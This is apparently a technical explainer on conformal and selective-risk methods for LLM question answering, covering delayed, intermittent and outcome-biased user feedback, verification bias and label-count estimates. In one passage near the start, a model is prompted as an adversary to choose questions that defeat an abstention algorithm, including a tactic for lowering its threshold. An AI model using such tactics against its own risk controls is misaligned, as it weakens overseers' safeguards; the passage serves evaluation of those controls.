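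Unlocking allowed the algorithm to meet a target it otherwise missed. Exp3-IX controlled risk reliably only in much longer runs, for which Lee and colleagues repeated the data up to 3 million rounds. ExAUL also performed far better than its theorem guarantees. If the assistant answers half the questions, the bound for 30,000 rounds allows a selective risk of 0.34, which is higher than GPT-5.4's risk without abstention.

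Both methods met the target, so the lower risk under full feedback isn't necessarily an advantage. The cautious loss probably explains the lower risk, because a learner with more information gets closer to a threshold that is stricter than necessary. A test on longer answers fits this explanation. Lee and colleagues split 987 answers into 3,528 claims and treated each claim as a round, with a target risk of 0.30. ExAUL reached a risk of 0.25 and withheld 68% of the claims. With full feedback, the learner reached a lower risk of 0.21 but withheld 74%.

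In the second environment, the stream switched once between the two collections, alternated between them every 3,000 questions, or changed gradually. When the harder Natural Questions followed TriviaQA, Exp3-IX's selective risk jumped, while ExAUL's stayed under control. In streams that also switched to or from medical exam questions, ExAUL stayed close to the target but abstained more often on the medical questions.

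Lopsided mixtures were harder. With a target of 0.10 and 60,000 questions, GPT-5.4's selective risk was 0.070 when 20% of the questions came from Natural Questions and 0.138 when 80% did. Within each collection, the risk hardly changed with the mixture, staying at about 0.16 to 0.21 on Natural Questions and 0.05 to 0.07 on TriviaQA. Lee and colleagues attribute the pattern to the difficulty of the questions and call it graceful degradation. But an operator who promised 10% would still miss the target with the 80% mixture, and the answers shown to customers with harder questions would be wrong about three times as often.

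Tied scores are probably part of the cause. On Natural Questions, 44.5% of GPT-5.4's answers had the highest possible consistency score, and 14.8% of those answers were wrong. No threshold can separate these wrong answers from the correct ones with the same score, so a target below 14.8% on these questions can only be reached by abstaining almost always. When Lee and colleagues set such targets, the weights moved towards permanent abstention, and the selective risk of the few remaining answers exceeded the target. A better score would help with this problem, which a longer run would not fix.

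The third environment used GPT-5.4-mini as an adversary, with instructions to choose questions that would make ExAUL fail. It received a record of which earlier answers ExAUL had shown and whether they were right. At first it picked hard questions, and ExAUL responded by abstaining. It then mixed in questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly but with low scores, to lower the threshold again. Over 15,000 rounds, ExAUL kept the selective risk below the target of 0.20. The theorem allows for a stronger adversary than this one, which didn't have access to the algorithm or the scores.

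The fourth environment simulated conversations. GPT-5.4-mini played a user who asked GPT-5.4 up to ten questions about a passage before moving on to another passage, and a second copy of GPT-5.4-mini judged the answers. The selective risk fell steadily to about 0.11 after 15,000 rounds, against a target of 0.10. Without abstention, the risk stayed around 0.19.

Lee and colleagues also changed the score halfway through a run, from consistency to the probability the model assigned to its answer. After 30,000 rounds the risk was still above the target in some cases, but it came closer to the target in runs of 180,000 rounds. When they replaced half of the scores with random numbers, ExAUL's risk stayed near the target, but it abstained more often.

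### If users don't rate every answer truthfully

ExAUL requires a label in every round in which it shows an answer. Its guarantee applies to those labels, so if they are wrong, ExAUL controls the wrong quantity.

Lee and colleagues tested part of this assumption by randomly flipping labels in the Natural Questions runs, which had a target of 0.20. The table shows the true selective risk.

| Labels | GPT-5.4 | LLaMA 3.1 |
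|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.181 | 0.199 |
| 10% flipped in both directions | 0.191 | 0.193 |
| 20% flipped in both directions | 0.229 | 0.197 |
| 20% of right answers marked wrong | 0.224 | 0.183 |
| 20% of wrong answers marked right | 0.195 | 0.223 |

With up to 10% of labels flipped, the risk never exceeded the target by more than 0.008. This is reassuring for labels from trained staff who occasionally make mistakes. But the flips were random and every shown answer still had a label, whereas ordinary users' errors are not random and they leave some answers unlabeled.

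Users of Google's coding assistant rated 0.6% of turns. If the support operator leaves the weights unchanged after an unrated answer, that answer has the same effect as a right one. At that rating rate, even if every answer were wrong, the average recorded loss of showing one would be 0.006 × 0.990, or about 0.006, while every abstention would still have a loss of 0.109. The weights would therefore move towards showing every answer. The operator could instead ignore all unrated rounds and a matching share of the abstentions. With 60 usable rounds a day, a run as long as those in the experiments would then take 500 days.

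User reactions can be much less informative than randomly flipped labels. In Huang's ChatGPT data, the objection rate was 19% for challenges answered correctly and 24% for those answered incorrectly. If the support operator's customers objected at the same rates, and the operator recorded every objection as a wrong answer and everything else as a right one, the recorded error rate would be 19.5% in the assistant's best bin, where 10% of answers are wrong, and 22% in its worst, where 60% are wrong.

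With a target of 10%, both bins look too risky, and ExAUL would withhold nearly every answer. Raising the target to 25% makes both look safe, so customers would see every answer in the worst bin. Huang's rates come from disputes about opinions and facts that users had already stated, so they may not carry over to questions about refunds. But random flips of up to 20% don't test this case, because they leave most wrong answers correctly labeled, while Huang's rates would label 76% of them as right.

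## Feedback that comes late or only some of the time

All the methods so far assume that if a label comes, it comes before the next question. Gammerman and Vovk (2008), in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, question this assumption with the example of a mail-sorting centre where software reads the zip codes. If a human teacher immediately gave the correct code for every envelope, the centre wouldn't need the software. Realistic teachers are "lazy", checking perhaps every tenth envelope, or "slow", answering only after local post offices have had time to report mistakes.

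Conformal prediction can still reach its target error rate with late or occasional feedback if the questions are independent draws from one distribution. If labels arrive at the end of rounds n_1, n_2, n_3, ..., each for some earlier question, the long-run error rate converges to the target if and only if the ratio n_k / n_(k−1) tends to 1. A label every tenth round meets this condition, and so do labels in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16, ..., which would give the support assistant only 100 labels in its first 10,000 questions. Labels in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, ... do not, because the ratio stays at 2. On that schedule, by the time each new label arrives, half of all predictions so far have relied on the same set of labelled examples. If that set is unrepresentative, there aren't enough other rounds to average out its effect on the error rate.

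The guarantee is weaker when labels come late (a "slow teacher") or only in some rounds (a "lazy teacher"). If each label arrives right after its prediction, a conformal predictor that breaks ties at random makes errors independently, with probability exactly α in each round. With slow or lazy teachers, only the long-run average error rate is guaranteed. The feedback schedule also can't depend on the outcomes, so the theorem doesn't cover customers who report wrong answers more often than right ones.

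### What a delay costs an adaptive threshold

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which moves its error level α_t after each hit or miss, doesn't need a stable stream. It can handle late labels by making each update when the label arrives. The rule becomes

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ Σ_s (α − err_s)

where the sum runs over the rounds s whose labels arrive in round t. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, prove that the average error still approaches the target if no label is more than D rounds late. Their version moves the score cut-off itself, but the same argument works for the level.

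Without a delay, the level starts to rise again as soon as it falls below 0, because the next set contains every reply and can't miss. With a delay, the new sets still can't miss, but the labels from up to D + 1 earlier rounds may not have arrived yet. Each of those rounds can turn out to be a miss and lower the level by another γ(1 − α). The level therefore never falls below −γ(1 − α)(D + 1), and by the same reasoning never rises above 1 + γα(D + 1). The delay widens the range of the level by an amount of order Dγ.

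Now add up all the updates, including those for labels that arrive after round T. The intermediate levels cancel as before, which leaves

Σ_t (err_t − α) = (α_1 − α_final) / γ ≤ α_1/γ + (1 − α)(D + 1)

The limit in both directions, after division by T, is

|average error − α| ≤ 1/(γT) + (D + 1)/T

For the assistant, with α and α_1 at 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the first formula gives these limits on the number of misses beyond the planned 10%:

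| Longest delay | D | Extra misses at most | Share of a year's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 21 | 0.0006% |
| One hour | 417 | 396 | 0.01% |
| One day | 10,000 | 9,021 | 0.25% |
| One week | 70,000 | 63,021 | 1.7% |

A smaller step size doesn't help, because the delay term doesn't depend on γ. No other update rule could do much better in the worst case. If the first labels take a week to arrive and the initial threshold is badly wrong, 70,000 sets can miss before anyone finds out.

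The step size does affect how the system behaves within these limits. Suppose again that raising the level by 0.01 raises the chance of a miss by 0.01. By a standard result on delayed feedback, the level then settles only if γD is below about 1.57, and settles without overshooting only if γD is below about 0.37. With γ = 0.005, those limits are delays of 314 questions (45 minutes) and 74 questions (11 minutes). If labels took a day, the level would keep swinging between values that put every answer in the set and values that leave it empty, although the bound would still guarantee the right average coverage. To prevent overshooting with that delay, the operator would need a step size below 0.00004.

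### Interleaved copies

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, by El Halabi and Brandt (2026), takes another approach, for labels that always arrive after the same number of rounds τ. The update is

α_{t+τ} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

With τ = 5, the level in round 6 depends only on the level and outcome of round 1, the level in round 7 only on those of round 2, and so on. The system in effect runs five copies of ACI, with the first handling questions 1, 6, 11 and 16 and the second handling questions 2, 7, 12 and 17. Each copy receives the outcome of its last set before it produces the next, so the ordinary ACI proof, which assumes no delay, applies to each copy.

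Pending labels don't make the copies overshoot, but each copy has to find the right level by itself. The bound on the average error is τ times the ordinary one. If each label arrives in time for the hundredth question after its own, the assistant needs 100 copies. Each copy can produce up to 21 extra misses, or 2,100 in total, while the limit for a single shared level is 110. The copies also react slowly. At γ = 0.005, a copy needs 138 updates to halve a gap, which takes 13,800 questions because each copy gets only one question in a hundred.

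A larger step can make up for some of this. El Halabi and Brandt show that Gibbs and Candès's formula for the best step size, √(2d), still holds if d is the average movement of the ideal level over the whole delay instead of one round. In the earlier example, the ideal level moved by 0.125 a day and the best step was 0.005. If the level drifts steadily, it moves by 0.00125 over 100 questions, and the best step for the copies is 0.05. With that step, they need about 1,400 questions to halve a gap.

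### Delay and the memory of the process

A late label is useful only if it is still informative about current questions. El Halabi and Brandt measure this with the ratio r = τ/L, where τ is the delay and L is the memory of the process, defined as the time it takes for the correlation between past and future errors to fall to about 37% of its initial value. If each forecast error is 0.95 times the previous one plus fresh noise, L is 19.5 steps. With a factor of 0.99, L is 99.5 steps. A delay of 20 steps is therefore long for the first process but short for the second.

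They tested the ratio on simulated forecast errors, with runs of 7,000 steps, a target miss rate of 10%, delays from 1 to 40 steps and a range of step sizes. They scored each interval by its width, plus 20 times the outcome's distance from the interval if it fell outside, so lower scores are better. When the errors were independent, delay made no difference. The score was about 4.15 with the smallest step size at every delay, and larger step sizes made it worse.

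For errors with memory, the score depended on the delay mainly through r. Plotting the score against r instead of the raw delay reduced the scatter between processes by 79%. When r was well below 1, large steps worked best and the score could fall far below 4.15. It fell to about 2.3 at a factor of 0.99 and a delay of one step, though coverage at that factor dropped to between 83% and 86%. Once r passed 1, the advantage disappeared and the best step size was close to the smallest available.

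The ratio r explained less in other processes. When only the size of the errors was persistent, as with volatility in stock prices, it reduced the scatter by 46%. When the process jumped at random between two regimes, it didn't align the overall scores. In separate tests with a single abrupt shift, longer delays generally deepened the temporary loss of coverage but affected its duration less consistently.

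For the support assistant, a short outage and a new model version would call for different responses. Suppose the errors caused by outages have a memory of six hours and labels take a day to arrive, so that r is 4. Only about 2% of the correlation is left when a label arrives, and an operator who reacts strongly to it will tighten the threshold after the fault has passed. The effects of a new model version last for weeks, so labels that arrive a day late are still worth acting on. These examples are extrapolations, since the simulations didn't include language models or user feedback.

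### No complaint, or no complaint yet

With user feedback, unlike in the cases so far, an operator often can't tell whether a label is pending or will never come. Online advertisers have the same problem. A click on an advertisement may lead to a purchase minutes later or, as Wang and Simeone note, up to a month later. Until the purchase, it looks the same as a click that leads to nothing.

Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling Delayed Feedback in Display Advertising* (2014) treats whether a purchase will happen and when it will happen as two separate quantities. Let p be the probability that a click ever leads to a purchase, and let the delay follow an exponential distribution with rate λ. The probability of having seen no purchase after a time e is

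(1 − p) + p · exp(−λe)

The first term represents clicks that will never lead to a purchase, and the second represents clicks that will lead to one but haven't yet. The method estimates p and λ together, and both can depend on the features of the advertisement and the user. A click without a purchase is therefore weak evidence that none will follow if the click is recent, and strong evidence if it is old.

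The same formula applies to complaints. Suppose for simplicity that every wrong answer eventually draws a complaint, that no right answer does, and that 60% of complaints arrive within a day. If 2,000 of the assistant's 10,000 answers in a day are wrong, customers will have complained about 1,200 of them a day later. An operator who counts every answer without a complaint as correct would then estimate accuracy at 88% instead of 80%. Of the 8,800 answers without a complaint, 800, or 9%, will still draw one. That share falls to 1.6% after three days and 0.04% after a week.

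Ignoring the silent answers and counting only the labels received can cause an error in the other direction. Suppose users eventually label 5% of answers, whether right or wrong, but report wrong ones sooner:

| | Labels in the end | Share arrived after one day | Labels after one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 400 | 20% | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Accuracy among labels | 80% | | 57% |

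After one day, the assistant appears to be right 57% of the time. The individual labels are correct, and the final sample will be representative.

Two simple corrections are possible. The operator can wait and compute accuracy only for answers old enough that all their labels have arrived. Or the operator can divide each count by the share of its labels that should have arrived, which gives 80/0.2 = 400 and 60/0.6 = 100 and restores the 80%. The second method gives an estimate after a day, but it needs arrival shares estimated from older answers, and it becomes inaccurate if users start to respond faster or more slowly.

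An adaptive threshold is less vulnerable to this bias than a daily accuracy report, because the delay bound holds for any pattern of delays up to D, even if negative feedback arrives sooner than positive feedback. In a steady stream, the labels that arrive on a given day come from many earlier days and contain the correct mix of positive and negative. The bias matters after a launch, after a change of model or while traffic is growing quickly, when a large share of the arriving labels concern recent answers.

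Chapelle's model can't tell whether an answer that will never draw a complaint is correct. Many customers who receive a wrong answer simply leave.

### Labels in some rounds only

Most answers never get a label at all. Under intermittent feedback, a label arrives in round t with probability q_t, which may depend on the question but not on whether the answer was right. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, studied this for robots that sometimes receive corrections from a human expert. They use inverse-probability weighting, which for ACI gives

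α_{t+1} = α_t + γ (o_t / q_t)(α − err_t)

When a label arrives, the level moves 1/q_t times as far as usual, and it stays unchanged in rounds without a label. This weighting keeps the expected update the same as under full feedback, as in Wang and Qiao's method.

If q is the same in every round, the weighting only rescales the step size. It matters when some questions get labels more often than others. Suppose half of the assistant's questions concern billing, where 50% get a label, and half are technical, where 5% do, so there are ten billing labels for every technical one. Without weighting, a target of 10% would be met on the labelled questions if the miss rate were 6.5% for billing and 45% for technical questions. The miss rate over all questions would then be almost 26%. Weights of 2 for billing labels and 20 for technical labels give both halves equal influence, and the rule steers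 the overall average to 10%.

The price is a larger range for the level, as with delay. A single weighted update can carry the level up to γ/q_min past 0 or 1, where q_min is the smallest labelling probability. The expected average error therefore satisfies

|expected average error − α| ≤ 1/(γT) + 1/(q_min · T)

Zhao and colleagues state a bound of this kind for the error in every run, but it can hold only on average over runs. If each round has a 10% chance of getting a label, about one run in 38,000 gets none in its first 100 rounds. In such a run, an initial threshold that always misses would miss in all 100 rounds.

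The difference between an average and a single run becomes serious when labels are rare. With q = 1%, 10,000 questions and γ = 0.005, the bound on the expected gap is 0.03, compared with 0.02 under full feedback. That looks like a small loss. But each label now counts 100 times:

| Share of rounds with a label | Weight | Change in level after a miss | Change after a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −0.0045 | +0.0005 |
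| 10% | 10 | −0.045 | +0.005 |
| 1% | 100 | −0.45 | +0.05 |

With 1% feedback, one reported miss lowers the level from 0.10 to −0.35. The assistant then shows every standard reply to every question until seven hits bring the level back to 0, which takes about an hour and 40 minutes. The average update is the same as under full feedback, but its mean square is 100 times as large. To keep the fluctuations as small as under full feedback, the operator must reduce γ by a factor of 100, to 0.00005. Halving a gap then takes about 13,800 questions, or about 33 hours, instead of 20 minutes.

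Zhao and colleagues saw this drawback in forecasts of Amazon's stock price, with 10% of the outcomes revealed and a 90% coverage target. They compared the weighted update with the same update without the division by q. At the largest learning rate, both reached similar coverage, but the weighted version produced much wider intervals. At the two smaller learning rates, its intervals were tight and its coverage was close to the target. When the learning rate was small, it also had better coverage than the unweighted version, as expected, since its steps are ten times as large.

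### Prior knowledge in place of labels

When labels are rare, knowledge of where the threshold is likely to lie becomes more valuable. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, add such knowledge to the weighted update through mirror descent, a form of gradient descent that takes its steps on a transformed scale. The operator supplies a prior distribution for the scores of correct answers. The algorithm then moves the cut-off r by equal steps in

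F(r) + σr

where F(r) is the share of scores that the prior places below r, and σ is a small positive constant. One update moves the cut-off by roughly the step divided by (prior density at r + σ). Where the prior expects many scores, a small movement already changes the coverage a lot, so the cut-off moves carefully. Where it expects few, the cut-off moves quickly. With σ = 0.05, a step of 0.05 moves the cut-off by 0.012 where the density is 4 and by 0.17 where it is 0.25.

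A poor prior can slow the method down but doesn't harm the long-run average error, because the error bound still shrinks as T grows. The bound depends on the labelling probability only through its smallest value, so one rarely labelled kind of question weakens the bound for the whole stream.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on locating a device in one of three buildings from the strength of its wireless signals. They trained the model on 1,000 examples from the first building, 2,000 from the second and 8,000 from the third. They then revealed outcomes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively, so labels were rarest where the model had the most training examples. Over 2,400 rounds, the method's miss rate converged to the 10% target, and its cumulative loss was lower than that of the plain weighted update. A Bayesian method that used the same prior but has no coverage guarantee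 ended with too many misses.

All the weighted methods need the true values of q_t, and they assume that whether a round is labelled doesn't depend on its outcome. Tu and Giesecke prove that coverage in unlabelled rounds can't be identified from what a system observes, so data can't replace this assumption. Two deployments with identical records may have different miss rates in those rounds. Tu and Giesecke's guarantee assumes that labels are missing completely at random.

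### Following only a few pending cases

Labels can be both late and rare when following up on a case costs money. A hospital can track only so many discharged patients, and a company can have only so many answers under expert review. Wang and Simeone study a system that can track at most K pending cases. If it stops tracking a case before the label arrives, the label is lost.

A system that tracks only the K most recent cases loses any label that takes K rounds or more to arrive. Wang and Simeone instead decide at random which cases to follow and for how long, and weight each label by the inverse of the probability that the system would still be tracking the case when the label arrived. They skip cases in which the set contains every answer or none, since the outcome is already known. If nothing is known about the delays except their maximum D, the best design under their bound is to pick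 a small random share of cases and follow each one until its label arrives, provided there is room.

Apart from the start-up term, the expected gap from the target is then at most 6.4 × (D/T)^(K/(K+1)). Suppose an assistant answers a million questions (T) and its labels arrive up to 1,000 questions late (D). Following every case would require keeping up to 1,001 open at once. The bound is 0.20 with one open case (K = 1) and 0.015 with seven (K = 7). A capacity that grows with the logarithm of T/D is enough to match the rate of a system with unlimited capacity.

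One experiment used 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, answered by a system that retrieves passages and extracts answers from them. The loss was the lack of word overlap between the reference answer and the best answer in the set, and the target loss was 0.3. The researchers drew the delays at random, with a mean of 30 rounds and a maximum of 100, and averaged the results over 1,000 trials.

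- With up to four tracked cases, following the most recent ones yielded almost no labels, and the loss stayed close to 1. This policy needed 16 cases to approach the target.
- The random designs converged faster as capacity grew, and the version that knew the distribution of delays kept the loss near the target with eight tracked cases at every mean delay tested, from 10 to 50 rounds.
- With 32 tracked cases, that version's sets were about as small as those of a system that tracked everything.

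Knowing the distribution of delays helps only if each delay is independent of the others. In an image classification test with four tracked cases, Wang and Simeone made periods of slow and fast feedback last a long time. The loss rose to almost twice the target for the version that assumed independent delays, but stayed close to the target for the version that used only the maximum delay. Customer reports probably also come in slow and fast periods, such as around weekends and holidays, so the version that uses only the maximum delay is the safer choice for a support operator. It produces larger sets and, like all weighted methods, controls the error only in expectation.

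### How many labels are enough

An operator needs far fewer labels to set one threshold than to calibrate a whole range of scores.

Suppose a random 2% of the assistant's 10,000 daily answers get a label, and ACI updates the threshold only when a label arrives. One day then gives T = 200 rounds. The table uses the original ACI bound with a target of 0.1 and the same assumptions about the miss rate as before.

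| Step per label | Bound on the gap | Extra misses at most, out of 200 | Questions to halve a gap | Typical fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.905 | 21 | 6,900 | ±1.5 points |
| 0.05 | 0.095 | 3 | 700 | ±4.7 points |

With the usual step of 0.005, the bound after a day guarantees nothing, since it allows every set to miss. The tighter limit on extra misses is more useful, but still allows a miss rate of about 20% instead of 10%. A step of 0.05 lowers the bound to 0.095 and makes the threshold react ten times as fast, but also causes larger fluctuations. Using this step gives the same rule as the weighted update with γ = 0.001.

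Both limits concern the 200 labelled answers. Because the labels are a random sample, the miss rate over all 10,000 answers should be similar, but with 200 labels the two rates typically differ by about 2 percentage points.

Calibration is much more demanding, because each confidence bin needs its own labels. Hoeffding's inequality says that for n independent labels, the observed accuracy differs from the true one by ε or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2nε²). For an error within 0.05 at 95% confidence, this gives

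n ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 738

One bin therefore needs about 740 labels. Ten equally used bins need about 7,400, which takes about 370,000 answers, or 37 days, at a labelling rate of 2%. For all ten estimates to be within 0.05 at the same time with 95% confidence, each bin needs about 1,200 labels, which takes 60 days. Users of Google's coding assistant rated only 0.6% of turns, and at that rate even collecting 7,400 labels would take four months.

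Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it allows for right and wrong answers being equally common. If the accuracy in a bin is about 0.9, the usual normal approximation requires roughly 140 labels, and ten such bins would take a week to fill. But the calculation also assumes that accuracy stays constant while the labels accumulate. Over 37 days, the products and policies that a support assistant covers are likely to change, and its model may change too.

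### Pooling and shrinkage

An operator needs fewer labels if each one informs more than one estimate. With Platt scaling, each of the 200 daily labels helps correct the whole range of scores. The method assumes that a straight line on the log-odds scale describes the error. For the day of answers tabulated at the start, the line left gaps of up to 0.03, which is below the 0.05 target for the bins.

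Shrinkage, which MARGIN applies to its correction factors, is a compromise between separate and pooled estimates. Suppose a bin has collected 20 labels in a day with an accuracy of 0.70, while the pooled correction predicts 0.85. With MARGIN's constant of k = 100, the bin's own accuracy gets a weight of 20/120, so the estimate is 0.825.

The constant k reflects how far the operator expects bins to deviate from the pooled prediction. Its best value is the variance of a single label divided by the variance of those deviations. At an accuracy of 0.8, a label has a variance of 0.16, so k = 100 is right if the deviations are typically about 0.04. If the pooled prediction is also accurate, shrinkage reduces the typical error for a bin with 20 labels from 0.089 to 0.037. Without shrinkage, the bin would need about 120 labels to reach the same error.

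If a bin differs from the others by much more than 0.04, shrinkage hides the difference. A true deviation of 0.15 would leave an average error of 0.125 after the first day and 0.075 after five days. This affects rare and unusual questions most, because they have few labels of their own and are the most likely to deviate.

Tu and Giesecke pool outcomes across separate streams instead of bins. Their method sets the threshold for one unit from the latest outcomes of other units, giving more weight to those whose past data resemble the target's. One of their examples uses completed US trading sessions to calibrate forecasts for the Tokyo market before it opens. A firm that runs support assistants for many shops could use labels from shops where staff check answers promptly to set thresholds for the others. On four real datasets from finance, retail and electricity, using other units' outcomes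 helped most when the target had few labels of its own, and the ACI-type updates contributed more as its labels accumulated.

The method assumes that units with similar histories also have similar scores, and that assumption can't be checked in advance. Tu and Giesecke construct two cases that look identical until the target's outcome arrives, even if all the target's earlier outcomes are known. The borrowed threshold never misses in one case and misses half the time in the other.

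## Feedback biased by which answers users check and rate

The weighted updates described above assume that the chance of getting a label doesn't depend on whether the answer was right. Customer feedback can easily violate this assumption, because someone whose refund arrives on time has little reason to come back and confirm that the model's instructions were right, while someone whose refund fails has a reason to complain. Medical researchers had the same problem when they evaluated diagnostic tests using only patients whose disease a doctor later confirmed or ruled out.

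### Verification bias in medical tests

Studies of a new scan compare its results with a reference standard, such as a biopsy, that settles whether the patient has the disease, but many patients never get the biopsy. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains that a doctor can't take a sample if the scan shows nothing to sample, and that it can be unethical to put low-risk patients through an invasive procedure. Begg and Greenes warned in 1983 that leaving out the unverified patients can seriously bias estimates of a test's accuracy.

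Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients:

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Disease found | Estimated cases in the whole row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan was abnormal in 50 of the 55 who had the disease, which suggests that it detects 91% of cases. But doctors biopsied most of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of the others, so the sample contains too few of the cases that the scan missed. Begg and Greenes's correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those without a biopsy have the disease as often as those with one. That gives an estimated 117 cases, 67 with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans, so the scan detected only 57%. The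 share of healthy patients with a normal scan rises from 58% to 91%.

The disease rate within each row needed no correction. A patient with an abnormal scan has a 67% chance of disease (50 out of 75), whether or not the study accounts for the missing biopsies. This holds as long as the decision to biopsy depends only on the scan. De Groot and colleagues note that if doctors also consider symptoms, the rates within the rows become biased too. Researchers can then estimate the missing results from everything on record about each patient, but they can't determine from the data whether doctors also acted on unrecorded information.

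Researchers often overlooked the problem. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980 and found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of them. A later review found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

A related bias arises when different patients get different reference standards. In a study of a simple elbow test for fractures, patients who failed the test were X-rayed, while most of those who passed got a telephone call after 7 to 10 days. However, 181 patients who passed were also X-rayed. De Groot and colleagues used their results to correct the study's estimates and found that a pass was weaker evidence against a fracture than the study had reported. A support operator would make the same mistake by having staff label the low-confidence answers and customers label the high-confidence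 ones. If customers overlook errors that staff would catch, the high-confidence answers will look better than they are.

### Selective labels

Computer scientists call this kind of missing data the selective labels problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) cites a 2017 study by Lakkaraju and colleagues as earlier work on it. In the standard example, which is bail, a court learns whether defendants will return for trial only if the judge releases them, so nobody knows how often the jailed defendants would have returned.

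Judges also see things in the courtroom that never enter the record, so two defendants with identical files may differ in ways that affected both the judge's decision and the outcome. In that situation, the 2026 work derives only a range of possible values for an algorithm's performance. To get a single value, it assumes that among cases with the same recorded data, selection doesn't depend on the outcome, and that every kind of case has some chance of being labeled.

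The second condition often fails as well. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a kind of case may never appear in the labelled data if experts find it so easy that they always decide it the same way. If the support assistant's staff always take over disputes about card payments, for example, the operator will never learn how well the assistant would have handled them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem for current AI systems, which developers must evaluate on data collected under the decision process they hope to improve.

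For the support assistant, the consequences depend on how customers behave:

- They may decide whether to check an answer by looking only at its displayed confidence.
- They may rate wrong answers more or less often than right ones.
- They may misjudge answers, so that the labels themselves are wrong.

### Checks that depend only on confidence

Suppose customers check one in five answers from the lowest confidence bin but only one in a hundred from the highest, and always report correctly what they find. For the day of answers tabulated at the start, this gives:

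| Confidence bin | Answers | True accuracy | Share checked | Labels | Right among labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 1,000 | 0.40 | 20% | 200 | 80 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 2,000 | 0.65 | 10% | 200 | 130 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 7,000 | 0.90 | 1% | 70 | 63 |

The bins correspond to the rows of the medical table, and the accuracy measured in each bin is still correct on average, so histogram binning would work as usual. The overall average would be too low, because only 273 of the 470 labelled answers are right, which gives 58% instead of 80%. Weighting each bin by the number of all its answers, labelled or not, restores the 80%.

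The labels also make a threshold look more effective than it is. With τ at 2/3, the assistant would withhold 190 of the 197 labelled wrong answers (96%), but only 1,300 of the 2,000 wrong answers among all 10,000 (65%).

The operator can correct this figure using the bin sizes, but the result depends heavily on a few labels in the top bin, where each wrong answer found represents 100. The expected number found is 7, but chance could easily make it 4 or 10. With 4, the operator would conclude that the threshold withholds 76% of all wrong answers, and with 10, 57%.

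Cronin and Vickers found this instability severe in medical screening. In their example, finding 1 case instead of 2 among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans raises the corrected detection rate from 77% to 87%. They then simulated a screening study of 5,000 patients, 10% of whom had verified results, and measured how well the test separated sick from healthy patients on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The true value was 0.75, but the middle 95% of the corrected estimates ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. These estimates were about as imprecise as those from a study of 100 fully verified patients.

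Verifying more cases overall didn't necessarily help. When Cronin and Vickers verified 60% of patients but almost none with low test results, the estimates were as unstable as before. Similarly, thousands of extra labels on the assistant's doubtful answers would do little to improve the estimate in the top bin, which holds 70% of the answers and more than a third of the errors.

### Ratings that depend on correctness

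Bins no longer protect the operator if customers rate right and wrong answers at different rates. Let p be the true accuracy in some group of answers, r1 the share of right answers that get a rating, and r0 the share of wrong ones. For every answer given, the operator receives on average p · r1 positive labels and (1 − p) · r0 negative ones. The accuracy among rated answers is therefore

observed accuracy = p · r1 / (p · r1 + (1 − p) · r0)

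Dividing the positive labels by the negative ones gives the odds, and the fraction simplifies:

observed odds = true odds × (r1 / r0)

Taking logarithms, and writing logit(p) for the log-odds of p, we get

logit(observed accuracy) = logit(true accuracy) + log(r1 / r0)

The support assistant is right 80% of the time, so its odds of being right are 4 to 1. If customers rate 2% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the odds among rated answers are 4 × (2% / 10%) = 0.8, or an accuracy of 44%. In a day, 8,000 right answers bring 160 positive ratings and 2,000 wrong answers bring 200 negative ones. Although every rating is truthful, collecting more of them would only make the operator more certain of an incorrect accuracy estimate.

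Within the three bins, the same rates have this effect:

| Confidence bin | True accuracy | Positive ratings | Negative ratings | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 0.40 | 8 | 60 | 0.12 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 0.65 | 26 | 70 | 0.27 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 0.90 | 126 | 70 | 0.64 |

A calibrator fitted to these ratings would give answers in the top bin a confidence of 0.64. At the costs used earlier ($20 for a wrong answer and $3 for a review), the company reviews answers with confidence below 0.85. It would therefore review all 7,000 answers in the bin for $21,000 a day, although leaving them unreviewed would cost only $14,000 a day in errors.

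If the ratio r1/r0 is the same for all answers, the bias shifts every bin by the same amount on the log-odds scale, here log 0.2 = −1.61. Platt scaling would then learn the correct slope but the wrong intercept. The earlier fit to the three bins had a slope of 0.64 and an intercept of 0.36. With the biased ratings, the intercept becomes about −1.25, and a raw score of 0.95 turns into 0.65 instead of 0.90. An operator who knew the ratio could remove the bias by adding 1.61 to the intercept. Without knowing the ratio, the operator could still trust the ranking of the answers, because a constant shift keeps their order.

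But the ratio may well vary with confidence. Suppose the wrong answers in the top bin sound so convincing that customers report only 3% of them, but still report 10% of those in the lowest bin. The observed accuracy is then 0.86 in the top bin, close to the true value, but still 0.12 in the lowest. A line through these two bins has a slope of 0.94 instead of 0.64. The fitted scores would make the assistant look much better at recognising its own errors than it is, and changing the intercept wouldn't fix that.

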